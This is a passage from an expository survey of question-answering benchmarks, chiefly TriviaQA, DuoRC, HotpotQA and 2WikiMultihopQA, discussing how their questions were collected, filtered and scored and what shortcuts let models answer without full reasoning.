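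Clark and Gardner's results on the verified web questions show why the subset is useful. Their shared totals clearly beat joining the paragraphs into one text during training, but the two methods tied on the full web set. Clark and Gardner concluded that shared totals made the network better at finding clearly stated answers and worse at guessing the rest. Scores on the full set don't show this difference because both abilities raise them.

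Some of the verified questions may be unanswerable in the form researchers use. Sugawara and colleagues sampled 60 from the Wikipedia part and judged ten unsolvable. The accompanying texts averaged only 783 words, though, so shortening the documents may have removed some of the necessary passages.

### A hundred mistakes

Joshi and colleagues also examined 100 of BiDAF's wrong answers on the Wikipedia part. Three were valid answers missing from the key, and for another three the key itself was wrong. Twelve were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". They sorted the causes of the other errors as follows, sometimes giving one error more than one cause:

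| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The evidence did not contain the necessary facts | 19 |
| The answer was in the part of the document that they had cut off | 15 |
| BiDAF chose an answer from the wrong document | 7 |
| The evidence used different wording from the question | 29 |
| The answer required several sentences | 18 |
| The text contained similar names that misled BiDAF | 11 |

The top two rows, which account for up to 34 of the 100 mistakes, have nothing to do with how well BiDAF read the text it was given. Differences in wording were the largest cause. For example, one question asks for Truman Capote's last name before his stepfather adopted him. The article gives his birth name, Truman Streckfus Persons, and mentions the adoption in a later sentence, but never uses a phrase like "last name before".

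BiDAF's accuracy was also lower on longer questions, at 32% on those of twenty or more words compared with 50% on those of up to five. Longer questions give a reader more clues, so this suggests that BiDAF had trouble combining them.

### How the wording differs

Joshi and colleagues argue that collecting questions and evidence separately makes the task harder, and they support this with a hand-labelled sample of 100 questions from each of the Wikipedia and web parts. In the Wikipedia sample, 41% of the questions used synonyms for important words in the evidence, and 69% differed from it in sentence structure. For 40%, the necessary information was spread over several sentences, about three times the share in SQuAD, and 17% required some world knowledge. A question could have several of these labels. The web figures were similar.

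A different sentence structure doesn't necessarily make a question harder to answer, so the 69% is less impressive than it sounds. One of the paper's examples is "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?", where the evidence begins "The 1942 Battle of El Alamein in Egypt". A program that looked for the words "Battle of El Alamein" and returned the nearest country would be right, whatever the sentence structure. Differences in vocabulary make word matching harder than differences in structure do, but most of the sampled questions don't have them.

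Sugawara and colleagues' word-matching test gives stronger support to the claim. The sentence that shared the most words with the question contained the answer for only 20.5% of TriviaQA questions, less than half the share in NewsQA. Given only the first two words of each question, BiDAF scored 18.5 F1, about 12 points lower than on NewsQA. Neither word matching nor guessing from the opening words worked for about 60% of TriviaQA questions, twice the share in NewsQA. Sugawara and colleagues used only 430 TriviaQA questions, but a sample that small does not explain gaps this large.

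### Many clues and an answer that is always there

Questions that resist word matching may still have other shortcuts. Trivia writers know the answer and want players to reach it, so they add hints. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) points out that people who need information don't write questions this way, although it considers SQuAD's high lexical overlap a worse problem.

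One question with extra clues asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. In the audit, Joshi and colleagues considered it answerable from the last fact alone, since only Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City, so a question that appears to combine three facts may test only one. In their sample of 200 questions, 73.5% included a specific category for the answer, such as "politician" or "fragrant essential oil", which rules out most of the names in a document.

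Sen and Saffari measured how much of the question BERT needed. With only the first half of each TriviaQA question, it scored 45.8 F1, or 78% of its original 58.7, while on SQuAD it kept 48% of its score. With no question at all, it still scored 30.4 on TriviaQA, though some of these points may have come from giving no answer, since the test data included questions that the document did not answer. They also negated the questions, for example by changing "did" to "didn't". BERT still scored 42.0 against the original answers, so the negation had mostly not changed its output.

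Swayamdipta and colleagues built a network with one component whose only inputs were a candidate phrase, the words immediately next to it, and whether the phrase repeated a word from the question. Used alone, this component gave exactly the right answer for 19.8% of the Wikipedia development questions, compared with 52.2% for the complete network. This result does not depend on unanswerable questions.

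A program can do this well without the question because the documents are already about the people and things in it, and the final filter guarantees that each set of documents contains the answer. Nearly 93% of answers in the sample were titles of Wikipedia articles, so a program has to pick the right name from a text full of names. The right name also tends to recur. For a question about a villain who appeared in two James Bond films, the evidence mentions the correct answer, Jaws, 45 times. It mentions *Thunderball*, a wrong answer chosen by one component of the network, 25 times.

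Combining the mentions of each candidate raised Swayamdipta and colleagues' exact match score from 46.5 to 52.2. Some of that gain may come from counting names, and some from putting together facts stated in different places. When asked about a villain in *Doctor Who*, the network correctly chose Davros even though the evidence mentioned *Doctor Who* more often, so it did not simply pick the most frequent name.

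Other evidence suggests that BERT used more than isolated names. When Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences in each document, BERT's TriviaQA score fell from 58.7 to 38.7, the largest drop on any of their five datasets. The length of the documents may explain the drop, as with NewsQA, but the drop also fits the finding that many questions need evidence from several sentences.

Writing the questions before collecting the evidence therefore removes one shortcut, the wording that question writers copy from a text in front of them. It doesn't force a system to read, because the remaining clues may be enough to identify the answer, and a language model can recall many well-known trivia facts without any evidence. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the documents less helpful by mixing up to five evidence passages for each of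 500 TriviaQA questions with five added ones. In one version, a language model wrote the added passages to support a plausible wrong answer, so a system can't rely on there being only one suitable name.

### DuoRC

*DuoRC* (Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2018) also separated the questions from the evidence, but had people answer every question from the evidence. The dataset has two plot summaries for each of 7,680 films, one from Wikipedia and one, usually longer, from the film website IMDb. Crowdworkers wrote questions and answers from the shorter summary. A largely different group then answered the same questions from the longer summary, or reported that it didn't contain an answer, which happened in 13% of cases.

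This lets researchers compare how a system answers the same questions from two texts. In SelfRC, the system reads the summary that the question writers saw, and in ParaphraseRC it reads the other author's summary.

| Measure | SelfRC | ParaphraseRC |
|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence of important words shared with the text, as a share of the question | 38% | 21% |
| Items with names or key phrases from both question and answer in the text | 58.8% | 12.3% |
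| Average distance between these phrases, in words | 13.4 | 45.3 |
| BiDAF, F1 where the answer is a span | 57.5 | 26.3 |
| BiDAF, F1 on all test questions | 50.6 | 16.3 |

BiDAF's score fell by more than half when the text came from a different author. The greater length of the IMDb summaries explains little of this drop. When Saha and colleagues cut each one to about the length of a Wikipedia summary while keeping the answer, F1 rose by only 4.3 points over their usual method of selecting relevant sentences.

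But the fall doesn't measure comprehension alone, because the second summary often supports a different answer. Only 40.7% of the questions have the same answer in both versions, and for 37.8% the two answers have no words in common. One question about the film *Twelve Monkeys* asks what Dr. Railly confronts Cole with. The answer from Wikipedia is evidence of his time travel. The answer from IMDb is that a group called the Army of the 12 Monkeys poses a threat, which belongs to a different part of the story. A system that understood both the question and the second summary might well give a different answer and be marked wrong.

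The training data has the same mismatch. BiDAF scored 36.8 F1 on ParaphraseRC's span questions after training on SelfRC, but 27.6 after training on ParaphraseRC itself.

Current models may not need either summary. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) tested Gemini Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 on a new set of questions about popular films, giving them only each film's title and year. The models answered 39 to 41% of the questions correctly, where random guessing would give about 25%. Saha and colleagues had told their workers not to use anything they remembered about a film, and thought it unlikely that a worker would know the plot in detail. That assumption is much less safe for a language model trained on discussions of the same films.

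## Questions written over two linked paragraphs: HotpotQA

HotpotQA's question writers, like SQuAD's, could see the text that answered their questions and reuse its words. Yang and colleagues tried instead to make the questions demanding by requiring facts from two Wikipedia articles. Earlier multi-hop datasets had relied on databases, so their questions covered only the relations those databases recorded. Yang and colleagues wanted people to write multi-hop questions freely from ordinary text.

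### Choosing which paragraphs to pair

In a pilot study, the researchers gave crowdworkers arbitrary sets of paragraphs and found that most sets were unsuited to meaningful multi-hop questions. They therefore used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to choose pairs of paragraphs. They extracted every link in the first paragraph of every article in the October 2017 English Wikipedia and built a directed graph, in which an edge (a, b) means that the first paragraph of article a links to article b.

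A link often reflects a relation that a question can use. One of the paper's examples is "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader must first identify the singer as Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. Yorke is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but isn't named in the question. Yang and colleagues expected the linked article b to be about the bridge entity in most pairs.

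Some articles make poor bridges. Many articles link to a country without having much in common with it, and crowdworkers struggle to ask good questions about technical subjects such as the internet protocol IPv4. The researchers therefore chose bridge articles from selected categories of popular pages. They sampled linked pairs from each of 591 categories, judged whether someone could ask a multi-hop question about each pair, and kept the categories where this was usually possible.

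The collection program then repeated these steps:

1. With a probability of 0.75, it picked a bridge article b and a link (a, b) at random. A worker read the opening paragraphs of both articles and wrote a question that needed both.
2. Otherwise, it picked one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and drew two entries from it. Longer lists came up more often. The worker wrote a comparison question, which had to have a yes/no answer in half of the cases and an answer span in the other half.
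3. The worker marked the supporting facts, the sentences that determine the answer.

Yang and colleagues added the yes/no questions because some comparison questions can be answered from one article. For example, Iron Maiden are from the UK and AC/DC are from Australia. Someone who reads only the article on Iron Maiden can answer which of the two bands is from the UK, but needs both articles to say whether they come from the same country. However, a system can guess the answer to a yes/no question correctly half the time.

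Peng Qi, one of the dataset's builders, writes in a 2020 thesis that workers sometimes also saw hints about what a question on their pair of paragraphs might look like. Workers could earn bonuses for writing the most questions or for writing many per hour, but neither bonus depended on whether the questions needed both paragraphs.

### One question in full

Yang and colleagues illustrate the dataset with a question about two Seattle rock bands. It asks for the former band of a member of Mother Love Bone, and identifies him as the one who died just before the release of "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun. The worker had these two paragraphs, paraphrased here sentence by sentence:

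| Sentence | Article | Content | Supporting fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Return to Olympus* | This is the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun. | Yes |
| 2 | *Return to Olympus* | It came out after the band had split up and its singer Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, had died of an overdose in 1990. | Yes |
| 3 | *Return to Olympus* | Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam compiled the songs and released them on his label. | No |
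| 4 | Mother Love Bone | This rock band formed in Seattle in 1987. | Yes |
| 5 | Mother Love Bone | It was active until 1990. | No |
| 6 | Mother Love Bone | Its frontman Andrew Wood helped to make it prominent in Seattle. | Yes |
| 7 | Mother Love Bone | Wood died days before the planned release of its first album, *Apple*. | Yes |
| 8 | Mother Love Bone | The album came out a few months later. | No |

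A reader can start from sentence 7, which says that a man called Wood died just before *Apple* was due. Sentence 6 gives his full name, and sentence 4 describes the band. Sentence 2 mentions Wood as the singer of an earlier band, and sentence 1 names that band. Qi points out that this takes more than two hops, although there are only two paragraphs.

The example also shows that the hyperlink doesn't always lead to the bridge entity, the one a reader has to discover. Here that entity is Andrew Wood, but the link must lead to Mother Love Bone, which the question names, because only the paragraph on *Return to Olympus* mentions the other article's subject.

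The question also doesn't strictly need both paragraphs. Sentences 1 and 2 alone describe a singer who later joined Mother Love Bone, say that he died, and name his earlier band. The detail about *Apple* confirms that he is the right man, but it isn't needed to find him because their paragraph mentions no other candidate. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) found that this problem is common in HotpotQA, using both human readers and a neural network.

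### What the questions ask a reader to do

To see what kinds of reasoning the workers' questions required, Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand. They also classified 100 from the training data, after leaving out a group of mostly single-hop questions.

| Type | Example, shortened | Development and test | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge chain | Which team does the MVP of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic play for? | 42% | 38% |
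| Comparison | Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members? | 27% | 20% |
| Intersection of properties | Which former Pittsburgh Pirate had the nickname "The Cobra"? | 15% | 29% |
| Inference through a bridge | In what city is Marine Air Control Group 28? | 6% | 2% |
| Other, with more than two supporting facts | Which other towns merged into the ward that gave a camera store its name? | 2% | 7% |
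| Single-hop | | 6% | 2% |
| Unanswerable | | 2% | 2% |

In a bridge chain, the first hop answers part of the question. For example, a question about the team of the most valuable player at the Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, first requires identifying the player as Buddy Hield. His article then gives his team as the Sacramento Kings. In an inference through a bridge, the question does not mention or describe the bridge entity. Stanford NLP Group's *Beyond Local Pattern Matching* gives the example of finding the state where Yahoo! was founded. One article places the founding at Stanford University, the bridge entity, and another places Stanford in California.

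Intersection questions give two properties of the answer, each from a different paragraph. For example, one paragraph lists Dave Parker among several Pittsburgh Pirates, and the other gives his nickname, "The Cobra". A reader is supposed to use both properties, but one may be enough. Anyone who reads that Parker was a baseball player with that nickname can answer without checking his team, unless another player shared it.

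HotpotQA's files label questions only as "bridge" or "comparison", without these finer labels. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019) notes that this division reflects how the workers' paragraphs were paired, not the reasoning required. A score for "bridge questions" therefore mixes chains with intersections, and intersections can be much easier to answer with a shortcut.

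### How a 2018 model chose the test questions

The researchers filtered the 112,779 questions that workers wrote before choosing test questions. They first looked for workers who had ignored the instruction to use both paragraphs. A group of prolific workers had written more than 70% of the questions, and the researchers read about three to ten questions from each of them. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph, the researchers put everything by that worker into a training subset called *train-easy*, which has 18,089 questions. Because they sorted questions by worker, they missed single-hop questions written by other people.

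They then tested a neural network on the remaining 94,690 questions by three-fold cross-validation. They split the questions into three parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other two, so it never trained on a question before answering it. The network answered 60% of the questions correctly with high confidence, and the researchers moved these into training as well. They divided the rest at random among a further training subset, a development set and two test sets.

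| Subset | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| *train-easy* | 18,089 | Training |
| *train-medium*, which the network answered confidently | 56,814 | Training |
| *train-hard* | 15,661 | Training |
| Development set | 7,405 | Evaluation |
| Test set for the distractor setting | 7,405 | Evaluation |
| Test set for searching all of Wikipedia | 7,405 | Evaluation |

The questions removed from testing were still useful for training. Without training on supporting facts, the network scored 56.2 F1 on the development set. Leaving out *train-easy* lowered the score to 55.1, and leaving out both *train-easy* and *train-medium* lowered it to 43.6.

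Yang and colleagues filtered the test to concentrate on questions that current methods could not answer, since questions that every system gets right don't help rank them. But "hard" here means hard for one network in 2018, which is different from requiring more hops. In the researchers' samples, 92.0% of development questions were multi-hop, compared with 93.3% of *train-medium* questions, so the filter did not raise the share of multi-hop questions.

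The filter did change the mix of questions. Intersection questions made up 32% of the *train-medium* sample but only 15% of the development sample. Weighted by group size, these figures suggest that about a quarter of the questions that went through the filter were intersections. The samples are small, but intersection questions clearly make up a smaller share of the test than of the questions the workers wrote. A HotpotQA score therefore doesn't estimate how often a system would correctly answer a typical question from these workers.

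### The trouble with keeping what a model gets wrong

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting questions that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Filtering questions this way can remove whole skills from the test because the model used as the filter already has them. It can also favor a system that differs from that model without being better.

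Suppose people write 100 questions and the filtering model answers 60 correctly, which leaves 40 for the test. A new system correctly answers 30 of the 60 removed questions and 30 of the 40 that remain. Both systems answer 60 of the original questions correctly, but on the test the new one scores 75% and the filtering model scores zero. The new system's 30 failures on the easier questions don't lower its score because those questions aren't in the test.

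Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured such effects by filtering four datasets with 18 models. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed depending on which model did the filtering, and nearly every model fell several places when tested on questions it had helped select.

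The network used to filter HotpotQA's questions had the same design as the published baseline, so the baseline's score probably understates how well it would have done on unfiltered questions. The score is well above zero partly because the filter removed only questions that the network answered correctly and with confidence. The comparison with Phang and colleagues is inexact, though, because they used a more elaborate filter and their datasets did not ask for answer spans.

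Filtering may also select mistakes, since a question with a wrong answer key is hard for any model. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed, but could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. *RankJudge* (2026), which builds tests for models that grade conversations, likewise reports that its hardest items separate strong models best but are the most likely to have bad labels. In HotpotQA, 2% of the questions in each hand-classified sample were unanswerable, but the samples, with 100 questions each, are too small to show whether the filter increased the share of such questions.

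Benchmark builders still filter questions with models, sometimes with more safeguards. For *ARCH-B* (2026), four models attempted 2,200 candidate questions, and people then reviewed the 1,013 that at most two models had answered correctly. *DRBENCHER* (2026) used one model to filter questions that combine search with calculation, then repeated the filtering with a weaker model. The weaker model kept 78.8% of the questions that the first had kept, so about a fifth of the "hard" questions depended on which model was used as the filter.

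Ho and colleagues also used a model to sort the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, but they chose a single-hop model, which judges each passage separately. Removing the questions that such a model can answer at least targets the ability the benchmark should test, whereas HotpotQA's filter targeted difficulty in general.

### Two gold paragraphs and eight distractors

HotpotQA's distractor setting is a reading comprehension task in which a system receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the gold paragraphs that the worker saw, and the other eight are distractors that a program retrieved from Wikipedia by the words and word pairs they share with the question. In the open-domain setting, the system must find the evidence among the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The two settings have separate test sets so that nobody can find the gold paragraphs for the open-domain test in the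 distractor files.

Yang and colleagues' baseline was a version of Clark and Gardner's network with two additions. One classified the answer as "yes", "no" or a span, and the other predicted whether each sentence was a supporting fact. In 2018 this network scored 59.0 F1 and 45.5 EM for its answers on the distractor test set. On the development set, it scored 59.1 F1 on bridge questions and 55.1 on comparison questions.

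The researchers also made the task easier by giving the network less to read:

| Text supplied | Answer F1, development set |
|---|---|
| All ten paragraphs | 58.3 |
| The two gold paragraphs | 63.6 |
| Only the supporting facts | 67.0 |

Removing every irrelevant paragraph raised the network's score by about five points, and also removing every sentence that a person had not marked as necessary raised it by between three and four more. The score was still far from perfect, so most of the network's errors came from how it used the evidence, not from the distractors.

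Later systems did much better. The HotpotQA website's leaderboard shows several near 70 F1 by early 2019, some of them using BERT, and a best score of 85.0 in August 2023. Researchers still use the distractor questions, often in small samples. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) uses 50 from the development set, which the 2018 network had already filtered. Half of the 50 are comparisons, about twice the share in the original collection.

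### Scoring the answer and the supporting facts together

Training on the supporting facts as well raised the baseline's answer score from 56.2 to 58.3 F1 on the development set. The supporting facts are also used to test whether a system can identify the evidence for its answer. Precision is the share of sentences the system selected that the worker had also marked, and recall is the share of the worker's marked sentences that the system selected.

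Yang and colleagues combine these figures with the precision and recall of the answer's words. For each question, they calculate

P(joint) = P(answer) × P(support)

R(joint) = R(answer) × R(support)

Joint F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / (P(joint) + R(joint))

and then average joint F1 over all questions. Joint EM is 1 only if the answer and the set of supporting sentences are both exactly right.

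Suppose a system answers the question about the two bands with "Malfunkshun" but selects the five marked sentences and five others as support. Its answer has a precision and recall of 1. Its support has a precision of 5/10 = 0.5 and a recall of 5/5 = 1. Joint precision is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and joint recall is 1 × 1 = 1, so joint F1 is (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. Joint EM is 0 because the selected sentences don't exactly match the marked ones.

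The baseline reached 66.6 F1 on supporting facts but only 41.4 on the joint score. Two leaderboard entries from 2021 answered about equally well but had very different joint scores. One had 80.6 F1 for answers and 73.1 for the joint score, while the other had 80.4 and 52.5. The second system rarely selected the right set of sentences, so a user would have found its answers harder to check.

Selecting the correct sentences doesn't prove that a system reasoned from them. Marking whole sentences is also a coarse way to record an argument. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) observe in *R4C* that sentence 1 of the Malfunkshun example includes both the fact that the band made an album and the fact that it was a rock band, but only part of this is relevant to the answer.

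*Compiled Memory* (2026) used joint scores to evaluate instructions that a program had rewritten for the language model GPT-4o. An early version improved the answers but worsened the choice of supporting facts, which an answer score alone would not have shown. The paper's joint F1 scores are not directly comparable with official ones because it defines joint F1 as answer F1 multiplied by supporting-fact F1. The two formulas agree when the answer is perfect, but not in general. If the answer and the support both have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, the official joint F1 is 0.40 and the product is 0.44.

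## Questions generated from a knowledge base: 2WikiMultihopQA

HotpotQA's workers decided for themselves how to connect two paragraphs, and some of their questions need only one. For 2WikiMultihopQA, Ho and colleagues had a program make the connections, using facts from Wikidata, a knowledge base that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Wikidata stores a fact as a triple (s, r, o), which links a subject s to an object o through a relation r. For example, (La La Land, director, Damien Chazelle) records that Damien Chazelle directed La La Land. The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so a program can chain triples together. The chain specifies in advance which facts lead from a question to its answer.

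### Building one question

Consider three generations of an English noble family, all called John Cecil. Two triples record their descent:

1. (John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter; father; John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter)
2. (John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter; father; John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter)

A logical rule combines the two relations into one:

father(a, b) ∧ father(b, c) ⇒ paternal grandfather(a, c)

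If a's father is b and b's father is c, then a's paternal grandfather is c. The program puts the combined relation and a's name into a template of the form "Who is the [relation] of [name]?" The result is a question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl, and the answer is the 5th Earl.

The program takes its evidence from the summaries at the top of the Wikipedia articles on the 7th and 6th Earls. The 7th Earl's summary has to name his father, the 6th Earl, and the 6th Earl's summary has to name his father, the 5th Earl. These summaries are the gold paragraphs, and the 6th Earl is the bridge entity because the question doesn't mention him. The program marks the sentences with the two fathers' names as supporting facts and keeps the triples as a record of the reasoning.

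### Four types of question

| Type | Example | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Why did the founder of Versus die? | 86,979 | 45.2% |
| Comparison | Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins? | 57,989 | 30.1% |
| Bridge-comparison | Are the directors of *FAQ: Frequently Asked Questions* and *The Big Money* from the same country? | 40,160 | 20.9% |
| Inference | Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah? | 7,478 | 3.9% |

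A compositional question mentions both relations. The reader finds that Gianni Versace founded the fashion line Versus, and then that he was shot. An inference question, like the one about the Earl, gives only the combined relation, so the reader has to know that a grandchild is a child's child. A bridge-comparison question has four gold paragraphs, here one for each film and one for each director.

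Ho and colleagues based the rules for the inference questions on the output of AMIE, a program that searches knowledge bases for regularities, and kept 28 after checking them by hand. One rule is that the mother of a person's spouse is that person's mother-in-law. Inference questions are rare partly because the researchers removed many that might have had more than one right answer.

A program replaced the names in the 17,456 comparison questions in HotpotQA's training set with labels such as "person", and the researchers based their comparison templates on the resulting patterns. They wrote the other templates by hand, including 799 for compositional questions and 62 for bridge-comparison questions.

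### Conditions meant to force two hops

A chain of two triples doesn't ensure that a reader needs two paragraphs, since a single summary may mention everyone involved. For compositional and inference questions, the program therefore checks four conditions:

1. The summary of the starting entity mentions the bridge entity.
2. The summary of the bridge entity mentions the answer.
3. The summary of the starting entity does not contain the answer.
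4. The summary of the bridge entity does not contain the starting entity.

The first two conditions make the question answerable. The third rules out cases where the 7th Earl's summary also names his grandfather. The fourth rules out cases where the 6th Earl's summary names both his father and his son, because that summary alone would contain the whole line of descent. Comparison questions require only that each value, such as a date of birth, appear in the article on the person or thing it describes.

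These conditions make it hard to justify an answer from one paragraph, but a system can still guess it. The 6th Earl's summary names his father, the 5th Earl, so a system that looked for a father in any paragraph about an Earl of Exeter could return the right name without establishing how the 6th and 7th Earls are related.

Good distractors make such guesses less likely to succeed. For each question, Ho and colleagues retrieved the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs that shared the most distinctive words and word pairs with it. As distractors, they kept the eight highest-ranked paragraphs about the same types of entity as the gold paragraphs, or six for a bridge-comparison question, so that every question comes with ten paragraphs, including the gold ones. If the gold paragraphs describe a film and a person, the distractors should also describe films and people, so a system can't find the director by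 picking the only person.

Matching the types did not hide the gold paragraphs. *MuSiQue* (2021), which introduces a later multi-hop dataset, reports that a model picked out 2WikiMultihopQA's gold paragraphs with 92.0 F1 without seeing the question, while the same kind of model scored 67.6 on HotpotQA. The paper attributes this to distractors drawn from the whole of Wikipedia. On MuSiQue's own questions, the model scored 66.4 when each question came with 20 paragraphs that included distractors of this kind. It scored zero when the distractors were paragraphs suitable as gold paragraphs for other questions. In 2WikiMultihopQA's compositional and inference questions, one gold paragraph always mentions the subject of the other, which may also help a model identify the pair.

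### What a single-hop model could answer

Ho and colleagues tested the generated questions with a single-hop version of BERT, which averaged 86.7 F1 in five-fold cross-validation. The model solved 154,878 of the 192,606 questions (80%), and the researchers put all of these into the training data. They divided the other 37,728 equally among a harder training subset, a development set and a test set.

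In a later test, the single-hop model scored 55.9 F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 64.6 on HotpotQA. Ho and colleagues took the lower score as confirmation that their method and templates "guarantee multi-hop reasoning". But they had already removed every question a single-hop model could solve from the evaluation set, whereas HotpotQA's filter did not specifically target single-hop solutions. 2WikiMultihopQA's filter alone could therefore have produced the 8.7-point difference, whatever the quality of the templates. The 86.7 figure is the one that describes the templates themselves.

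The score of 55.9 is surprisingly high for questions selected this way. If the solved questions all scored 100 in cross-validation, the rest averaged only about 32 F1. But retraining can change a model's guesses, and about half the questions in the dataset offer a choice between two answers, so some of the earlier failures may have been due to chance.

The single-hop model's score of 86.7 shows that a system can answer questions generated from two-step chains without following those chains. It doesn't show that people could confidently answer most of the questions from one paragraph, because the model gets full marks for guessing "yes" correctly or for returning the only father it finds. Nor does a question the model fails necessarily need two hops, since it may be badly worded or have a wrong answer key.

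The experiments in *MuSiQue* support this, even though they used the filtered development questions. Every model was trained on the same 20,000 questions and given at least some of the paragraphs, except for one that was given only the question.

| What the model could use | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| The question and all ten paragraphs (best model) | 79.8 |
| The question and one paragraph | 60.1 |
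| All ten paragraphs, without the question | 50.1 |
| The question, without any paragraphs | 27.0 |

The model given one paragraph reached three quarters of the best score. The score of 50.1 is more worrying, since the corresponding figure for HotpotQA is only 18.4. A model that has found the gold paragraphs without the question can apparently often predict the question, perhaps because the templates cover so few relations.

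### A test on which a network did worse than chance

Ho and colleagues also argue that 2WikiMultihopQA is harder than HotpotQA, because HotpotQA's baseline network scored 41.0 F1 on it and 58.5 on HotpotQA. But the single-hop BERT, which can't combine paragraphs, scored 55.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so the need to combine facts can't fully explain the baseline's low score.

The results by question type suggest another explanation. These are the scores of a slightly extended version of the baseline on the test set:

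| Type | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 26.5 | 27.9 |
| Bridge-comparison | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| Compositional | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Inference | 41.1 | 62.6 |

The answer to a comparison or bridge-comparison question is either "yes" or "no" or one of two named things, so random guessing would score about 50. The network did much worse, possibly because the test questions are the ones the single-hop model got wrong. If some superficial feature of the paragraphs misled that model, it would probably also mislead another network trained on the 154,878 questions where such features gave the right answer. A low score on these test questions may therefore mean that a system has learned the dataset's usual patterns too well.

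Inference questions have by far the largest gap between EM and F1, and the example of the Earl suggests why. A system that answers with the father, "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter", matches five of the six words in the correct answer, for an F1 of 0.83. It would score the same by repeating the name in the question. Family members often share names, so F1 gives high partial credit to wrong answers on the questions where the system should tell them apart.

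### Writing out the chain of facts

A system can mark the right supporting facts without showing how they connect. Ho and colleagues therefore added a task that also requires the system to produce the triples that lead to the answer, such as the two "father" triples for the Earl. Their baseline predicted the relations from the question, then looked for their subjects and objects in the text. It often found one correct triple but almost never the complete set, and scored 14.9 F1 and 1.1 EM on the test set.

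Three graduate students did the same tasks on 100 test questions, choosing relations from a list. The bottom row uses the best of the three results for each question.

| | Answer F1 | Supporting facts F1 | Triples F1 | Triples EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.5 | 69.9 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Human average | 82.3 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| Human upper bound | 91.8 | 93.8 | 78.8 | 64.0 |

The baseline's answers scored 58.5 F1 on these 100 questions but 43.9 on the full test set, so these questions were probably easier than average.

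People lost points for triples partly because Wikidata often has several names for one person, while the answer key used only one. A student who wrote "Lord Exeter" for the 6th Earl would have identified the right man but had both triples marked wrong, because he appears in both. Ho and colleagues suspected that such variants were the main reason for the low scores. The variants may well explain why people did not score above 79, but they can't explain most of the baseline's difficulty, because the students faced the same problem and scored over four times as high.

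In December 2020 the researchers added alternative names and a scoring program that recognises them, according to the dataset's repository, Alab-NII's *2WikiMultihopQA*. On its leaderboard, a system from June 2022 scored 76.6 F1 for triples, close to the original human score, though the more lenient scoring may account for some of the gain. A system from August 2023 reached 90.9 F1 for answers.

A system that produces correct triples may not have used them to find its answer. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, trained one model to produce answers, supporting facts and triples together. This raised its answer score on 2WikiMultihopQA only slightly, from 77.9 to 79.4 F1, and did not make the model better at altered questions, such as one that asks for only the first step of a chain. Correct triples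 contributed to finding the right answer in only 37.5% of the cases they analysed.

### When Wikidata and Wikipedia disagree

2WikiMultihopQA also depends on a form of distant supervision. For each triple, the program looks for the first sentence in the subject's Wikipedia summary that contains the object and treats that sentence as expressing the relation. In an example from Ho and colleagues where this works, Wikidata records Lady Diana de Vere as the mother of Lord William Beauclerk, and the sentence with her name describes him as the son of Charles Beauclerk "and his wife Lady Diana de Vere".

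For the triple (Rakel Dink, spouse, Hrant Dink), the matching sentence describes Rakel Dink as a Turkish Armenian human rights activist and the head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. It contains the right name, but a reader can't tell from it that the two were married. A system that guesses "Hrant Dink" gets full marks, even though a careful reader might conclude that the text doesn't answer the question.

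The researchers tried to filter out such cases, particularly where the subject and object had similar names, but still found a mismatch in 8 of 100 randomly chosen training questions. The true share could be from about 4 to 15%. The sample is also a poor guide to the share in the test set, which contains only questions that the single-hop model failed, because that model had solved more than nine in ten of the training questions.

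In *CONRAG*, Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) checked all 6,785 compositional and inference questions in the development set. For 95 of them (1.4%), the name of the bridge entity was missing from at least one of the two gold paragraphs. This check would have missed the error about Rakel Dink, because it covered only whether names were present, not what the text said about them.

### Templates compared with human writers

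Templates gave Ho and colleagues control that HotpotQA's builders did not have. They knew every step to every answer without needing annotators, and could generate as many questions of each type as Wikidata allowed. Other researchers can also turn the recorded chains into new tests. Bänziger and colleagues replaced each question with one about how its starting entity and its answer are related, which made the bridge entity the new answer. Their system, which used GPT-4o to write its answers, named the right bridge entity 81% of the time.

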